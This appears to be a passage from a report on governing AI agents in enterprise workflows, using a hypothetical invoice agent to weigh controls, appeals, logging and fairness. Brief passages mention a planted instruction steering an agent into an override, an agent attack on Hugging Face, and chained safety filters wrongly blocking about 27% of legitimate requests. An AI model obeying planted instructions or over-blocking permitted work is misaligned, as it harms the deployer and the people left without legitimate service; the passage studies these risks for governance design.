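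Mutale, Kumar and Sivasubramaniam (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in Enterprise Workflows*, come closer to testing a principle. They designed five arrangements that combine limits on autonomy, teamwork between people and agents, and built-in guardrails, then compared them on several outcomes, including how clear it was who was accountable. Such comparisons are rare. Raji and Bashir found that nearly all of the 21 peer-reviewed works they examined were conceptual or legal, and called for studies of whether developers of agents actually build ethics into their designs.

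Nobody has compared organisations that follow Singapore's framework with similar ones that don't. The companies' accounts in its case studies show that parts of it are workable, and two of the case studies each describe tests of one norm. The trial with Google tested the norm that an agent should enter only the personal details an application needs, and the agent often broke it. At City Developments, testers used restricted accounts to check whether users could get data they had no right to see. Both cases concern privacy. For fairness, X0PA's account describes the checkpoints but doesn't report how many applicants from different groups pass them or how often recruiters overrule the agents.

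## What do ethical principles require that controls cannot supply?

The invoice agent's gateway, logs and approvals can all work correctly while the company treats its suppliers badly. Controls enforce decisions about what the agent should do and whose interests count, but somebody has to justify those decisions separately.

### A well-controlled agent with an unfair purpose

Suppose the finance director notices that small suppliers rarely argue about small sums. On the director's orders, staff change the agent's instructions so that it deducts €40 from every bill below €1,000, calls this a "processing adjustment" and refunds the money if the supplier complains. About 2,000 such bills arrive each month. If suppliers complain about 5% of them, the company takes €80,000, refunds €4,000 and keeps €76,000 a month.

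None of the agent's controls stops this. Every payment goes to a supplier on record and stays below the ceiling, and the agent has only the access its task needs. The change passed review. A replay of 300 past invoices found no errors, because only departures from the company's policy count as errors in that test. The log is complete and includes an owner's name. Each supplier has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

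An unfair policy can also have official approval. The Dutch tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud and reclaimed whole childcare allowances over small mistakes, and for years the courts accepted its strict reading of the law. A cabinet member resigned over the affair in December 2019. *Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) cites it when discussing software that stops people's benefits. Tighter permissions on the authority's computers would not have made its demands fair.

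Mittelstadt (2019) observes in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that work on AI ethics rarely questions whether an application is legitimate or what business interests lie behind it. This work's focus on how individual developers behave draws attention away from organisations and business models that do harm.

Defenders of design-level governance can answer that controls at least make a bad purpose visible. Human clerks could have made the deduction out of unwritten habit, but the agent needs an explicit instruction. The version history records who added that instruction and when, so an auditor could find it in minutes. A deployer can also require a justification before launch, as PwC Singapore does by having the owner of its report-drafting agent confirm that the agent serves a legitimate business need.

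This helps only if the person who looks is willing and able to object. A deduction that brings in €76,000 a month meets a business need, but the owner who confirms this works for the business. The company would need a reviewer who has no stake in the income and can refuse the use altogether. Some purposes are illegal however carefully the employer controls the system. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

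### Why written principles alone change little

Mittelstadt's main argument compares AI development with medicine. AI ethics codes have settled on principles much like those of medical ethics, which makes them look well tried. He thinks this is misleading, because medicine supports its principles with institutions that AI development lacks. The last column below applies his comparison to controls on agents:

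| What medicine has | What Mittelstadt found in AI development | What a control on an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| A shared aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put the patient's interests first | Companies that owe their main duty to shareholders | Nothing, because the control serves whatever aim the deployer sets |
| Long-established professional norms, revised after scandals | Developers from many backgrounds, with short and abstract codes | A record of past failures, if the deployer keeps one |
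| Tested ways of putting principles into practice, such as ethics committees and precedents | Design methods studied mainly in universities | Exact settings that people can test |
| Licences, malpractice law and boards that can end a career | Expulsion from a professional body, which rarely stops anyone from working | Enforcement against the agent, but not against the deployer |

Two people can both endorse fairness and hold different, reasonable views of what it demands. Mittelstadt points out that their agreement doesn't extend to the norms and requirements a designer derives from the principle, so each step of that derivation needs its own justification. For example, an employer that gives equally qualified applicants the same chance, instead of recommending the same share from every group, has to give a reason for that choice beyond everyone's support for fairness.

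Much of the evidence behind Mittelstadt's argument supports built-in controls. He cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them. Another study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students.

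A gateway, by contrast, applies its limits to every call, whether or not anyone remembers the code of ethics. In the memory tests by Shen and colleagues, a software filter stopped harmful actions, while an instruction in the prompt only slightly reduced them. A company that has no code of ethics but restricts its agent's database account does more for its customers than one that promises to protect privacy and then gives its agent the whole customer table.

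Controls therefore supply some of the enforcement that Mittelstadt found missing, but mostly for the deployer's benefit. A medical board acts for patients and can discipline a doctor even when the doctor's employer has no complaints. A gateway restrains the agent on behalf of the deployer, who can rewrite the gateway's rules, so outsiders can rely on it only where their interests match the deployer's. A payment to a fraudster costs the company money, so it has good reason to maintain the payment checks. It has no such reason to stop the €40 deduction, and it may never notice the harm an unfair shortlist does.

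Laws can protect outsiders better by making some controls compulsory and letting a regulator inspect them. In 2019, Mittelstadt thought stronger legal accountability was unlikely in the near term. The European Union has since adopted the AI Act, which allows penalties for deployers as well as developers. However, negotiators have agreed to postpone its duties for high-risk uses.

Mittelstadt also suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems. He finds it odd that society licenses professionals but not the people who build systems to replace professionals' judgement. Licensing developers would not cover many of the choices that matter for agents, because deployers make those choices. In the example, the finance director ordered the deduction, and the model's developer knew nothing about it.

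### When nobody can break the rule

A company that enforces its rules in software must also consider what happens when a rule is wrong for a particular case. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) distinguishes rules, which tell people what they ought to do, from technology that determines what they can do. A golf club could put up a sign telling drivers to keep their carts on the path. It could also use satellite positioning to keep the carts there, an example from Brownsword that *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) discusses. The second method works better, but the driver no longer decides whether to obey and can't leave the path to help someone who has collapsed.

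Brownsword worries that people who can't do wrong lose the chance to act well for their own reasons. Hildebrandt goes further in *Legal Protection by Design*, writing that a law nobody can disobey "is not law but discipline or administration". In her view, people can contest legal rules because the rules need interpretation.

Suppose the company's contracts say it will refuse bills sent more than 30 days after delivery "unless there is a good reason". A programmer codes this as a 30-day limit. Supplier 118's office then floods, and its bill arrives on day 35. A clerk reading the contract could accept the bill, but the software refuses it. As Hildebrandt explains, code makes, interprets and applies a rule in one step. The programmer has therefore decided what the clause means for every future supplier, including those in circumstances nobody thought of.

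Part of the critique doesn't apply to agents. On the usual view, the invoice agent has no conscience, so it loses nothing of moral value when the gateway blocks a payment. But the supplier loses the chance to argue, and the clerk can't make an exception.

Ződi and Bódig also think the critics exaggerate how new this is. Modern states already rely heavily on technical regulations, such as building safety standards, that leave people little choice in how they comply. With a built-in rule, humans are still responsible, but the responsibility shifts to those who design, introduce, run and profit from the system. The company therefore can't excuse the refusal by saying that the computer made it. But Ződi and Bódig deliberately leave aside the dangers to freedom, and supplier 118 may still go unpaid even when it is clear who is responsible.

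In *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2026), Boer and Sileno similarly argue that the usual controls on agents confuse what an agent ought not to do with what it cannot do. Engineers design for the expected case, whereas a legal system deals mainly with exceptional cases, in which somebody complains. Anyone who automates a decision should therefore be able to say how a complaint reaches a person with the power to change the outcome.

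The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates how a rule that makes sense for most users can obstruct the victim of an attack. The company said it had to install a Chinese model, GLM, to defend itself against OpenAI's agent, because safeguards against hacking got in the way. Legitimate requests are more likely to be blocked when several models work in sequence. If each of three models wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate requests, and the errors are independent, about 27% of those requests will fail.

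### What an appeal costs

Brownsword and Hildebrandt don't want to abolish built-in rules. Hildebrandt asks designers to make systems testable, so that people can contest the results, and counts logs as one way of supporting accountability. Brownsword lists conditions that a community might set before it accepts control by technology. He writes mainly about public regulation but wants private uses to meet the general principles too. For the invoice agent, some of his conditions could mean:

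| Condition | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| A human can override the system | Let the head of accounts pay a bill that the software has refused |
| People can appeal to a person | Let suppliers complain to someone who didn't write the rule |
| The measure is reversible | Keep refused bills in a queue instead of deleting them |
| The technical limit is no wider than the rule it replaces | Apply the 30-day check only to contracts with that clause |
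| The system doesn't trap people | Tell suppliers about the check, and don't punish employees who in good faith do what the software allows |

European data protection law already requires something similar in some cases. It restricts decisions made solely by software when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions, the person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. A rejected job applicant may be able to use this right, but a supplier that is a company can't. Brownsword also warns that the rule assumes both that people can see where a system made a decision and that the human reviewer will be confident enough to change it.

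An override weakens security because dishonest people can ask for one too. Suppose suppliers appeal against the refusal of 50 bills a month, each for €1,000. Ten are genuine and 40 are for goods that never arrived. If the company allows no appeals, it loses nothing, but honest suppliers go without €10,000. If a clerk accepts all the genuine bills and catches 80% of the false ones, the honest suppliers get their money and the company loses €8,000. If the clerk rushes and catches only 14%, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, the company loses €34,400 on average.

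Refusing all appeals is safe for the company because the harm falls on honest suppliers, so it is a decision about fairness even if the company records it as a security setting.

The company can reduce its losses by limiting what an override does. The head of accounts should be able to release one payment without switching off the rule, and the payment should still count towards the daily ceiling. The agent should have no access to the override, because a planted instruction could make the agent use it. For bills like these, the clerk could ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived. This takes longer than reading the complaint but should catch most false bills.

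Giving reasons also has a drawback. If the company tells a dishonest supplier that a €3,000 bill needed approval because it was above €2,000, the supplier can send two €1,500 bills next time. The company could instead say "we have no record of this delivery", which gives an honest supplier something to answer without revealing the threshold.

Brownsword concedes that a human appeal may make little practical difference where machines make better decisions than people, and Anthropic's classifier did catch far more dangerous commands than its testers did. But a reviewer on appeal can consider information the software didn't have, such as Supplier 118's explanation that its office flooded.

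### A log that also watches the clerk

Two principles can require opposite settings for the same control. A detailed log helps the company explain its payments, and it can protect a clerk from the unfair blame that Elish describes by showing how heavy the workload was. It also lets a manager measure how fast the clerk works all day. The accounts department might settle the conflict like this:

| What the log could record | Why someone would want it | Decision |
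|---|---|---|
| Who approved the payment | An auditor or supplier may ask | Keep with the payment record |
| What the screen showed | It shows whether the clerk could have noticed an error | Keep with the payment record |
| Response time and number of earlier approvals that day | They reveal rushed approvals, but also measure the clerk's work | Keep sealed for 12 months |
| Keystrokes, breaks and websites visited | They might explain a careless approval | Don't record |

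Nobody can look at the sealed data unless a payment is disputed. An auditor and an employee representative then have to open it together, and the clerk can ask them to. The manager who set the workload can't open it alone. Boer and Sileno's general reason for such a division is that someone who both gives the orders and interprets the rules can bend the interpretation to suit the orders.

Publishing only average response times would not protect either clerk in a department of two. If the average is 15 seconds and one clerk knows that hers is 20, she can work out that her colleague's is 10, assuming both handle the same number of payments. The owner can still test oversight with invented bills, recording only how many the department catches.

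The 12-month limit is a compromise. An annual audit should find most wrong payments in that time, while a longer period would expose the clerks' work habits for little benefit. If the company finds a wrong payment after 14 months, nobody will be able to show whether the clerk was overloaded, so the company should accept that it can't blame the clerk for haste.

An administrator can probably turn on all these records in a few minutes, but that doesn't entitle them to decide whether to do it. The head of accounts isn't neutral, because a log that shows only the clerk's speed can shift blame away from the person who set the workload. The clerk's consent doesn't solve this, since it is hard to refuse an employer. The employer should decide together with the employees' representatives, within data protection law, after the auditor has explained which records an audit needs. In Germany, works councils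 have a legal right of co-determination over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance.

Brownsword's ranking of regulators' responsibilities helps separate what they can negotiate from what they can't. He puts the conditions for any human community first, then a community's fundamental values, such as human rights, and then the balance between legitimate interests. If the community counts privacy among its fundamental values, the company can't give it up for a slightly better audit. Whether to keep response times for nine months or twelve is a matter of balance, and the people affected can reasonably negotiate it.

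Long memory causes a similar conflict, but it often benefits one person while exposing information about another. A buyer may want the invoice agent to remember for years that the sales manager at supplier 118 "gives a discount if asked before Friday". The buyer can agree to let the agent store his own preferences, but he can't agree on her behalf. She isn't there when the company chooses the settings, so someone such as the company's data protection officer has to represent her interests.

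### Who settles these conflicts in practice

Little research shows how the people who configure agents handle such conflicts. Raji and Bashir labelled only one work in their review as empirical, an interview study by Vu and colleagues, and the people interviewed had not yet worked with agents.

Two other studies provide indirect evidence, since neither asked participants to choose between two ethical principles. Few of the developers Pan and colleagues surveyed made governance their top priority, and most of the rules people wrote in Yan's experiment only postponed the decision.

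Mittelstadt gives a reason why companies might avoid the choice: consulting the people affected, employing an ethicist and resolving disagreements all cost money, and companies may drop ethical considerations that conflict with commercial aims. Developers are then left to interpret contested ideas as they see fit. He also notes that AI ethics initiatives favour problems that seem to have technical solutions. The danger is that people simplify a hard moral question until a computer can handle it, and then treat it as settled.

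This supports the suspicion that organisations govern what is easy to configure, as does the lack of sample controls against bias in Singapore's framework. A more favourable explanation is that companies sensibly start with limits on payments and data access because these prevent serious harm at low cost. Researchers would have to follow companies for several years to learn whether they go on to the harder problems.

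Boer, who works for the consultancy KPMG, and Sileno also argue that organisations struggle to keep their official AI policies, staff instructions, prompts and access controls consistent with one another, and so are slow to learn from unexpected cases. They give no figures, but a company can check for itself by writing down its norms before looking at the available settings, then noting which norms have no setting. A norm such as "a rejected applicant can get a meaningful explanation" will probably have none, because it requires someone with the time to write the explanation and the authority to reopen the case.
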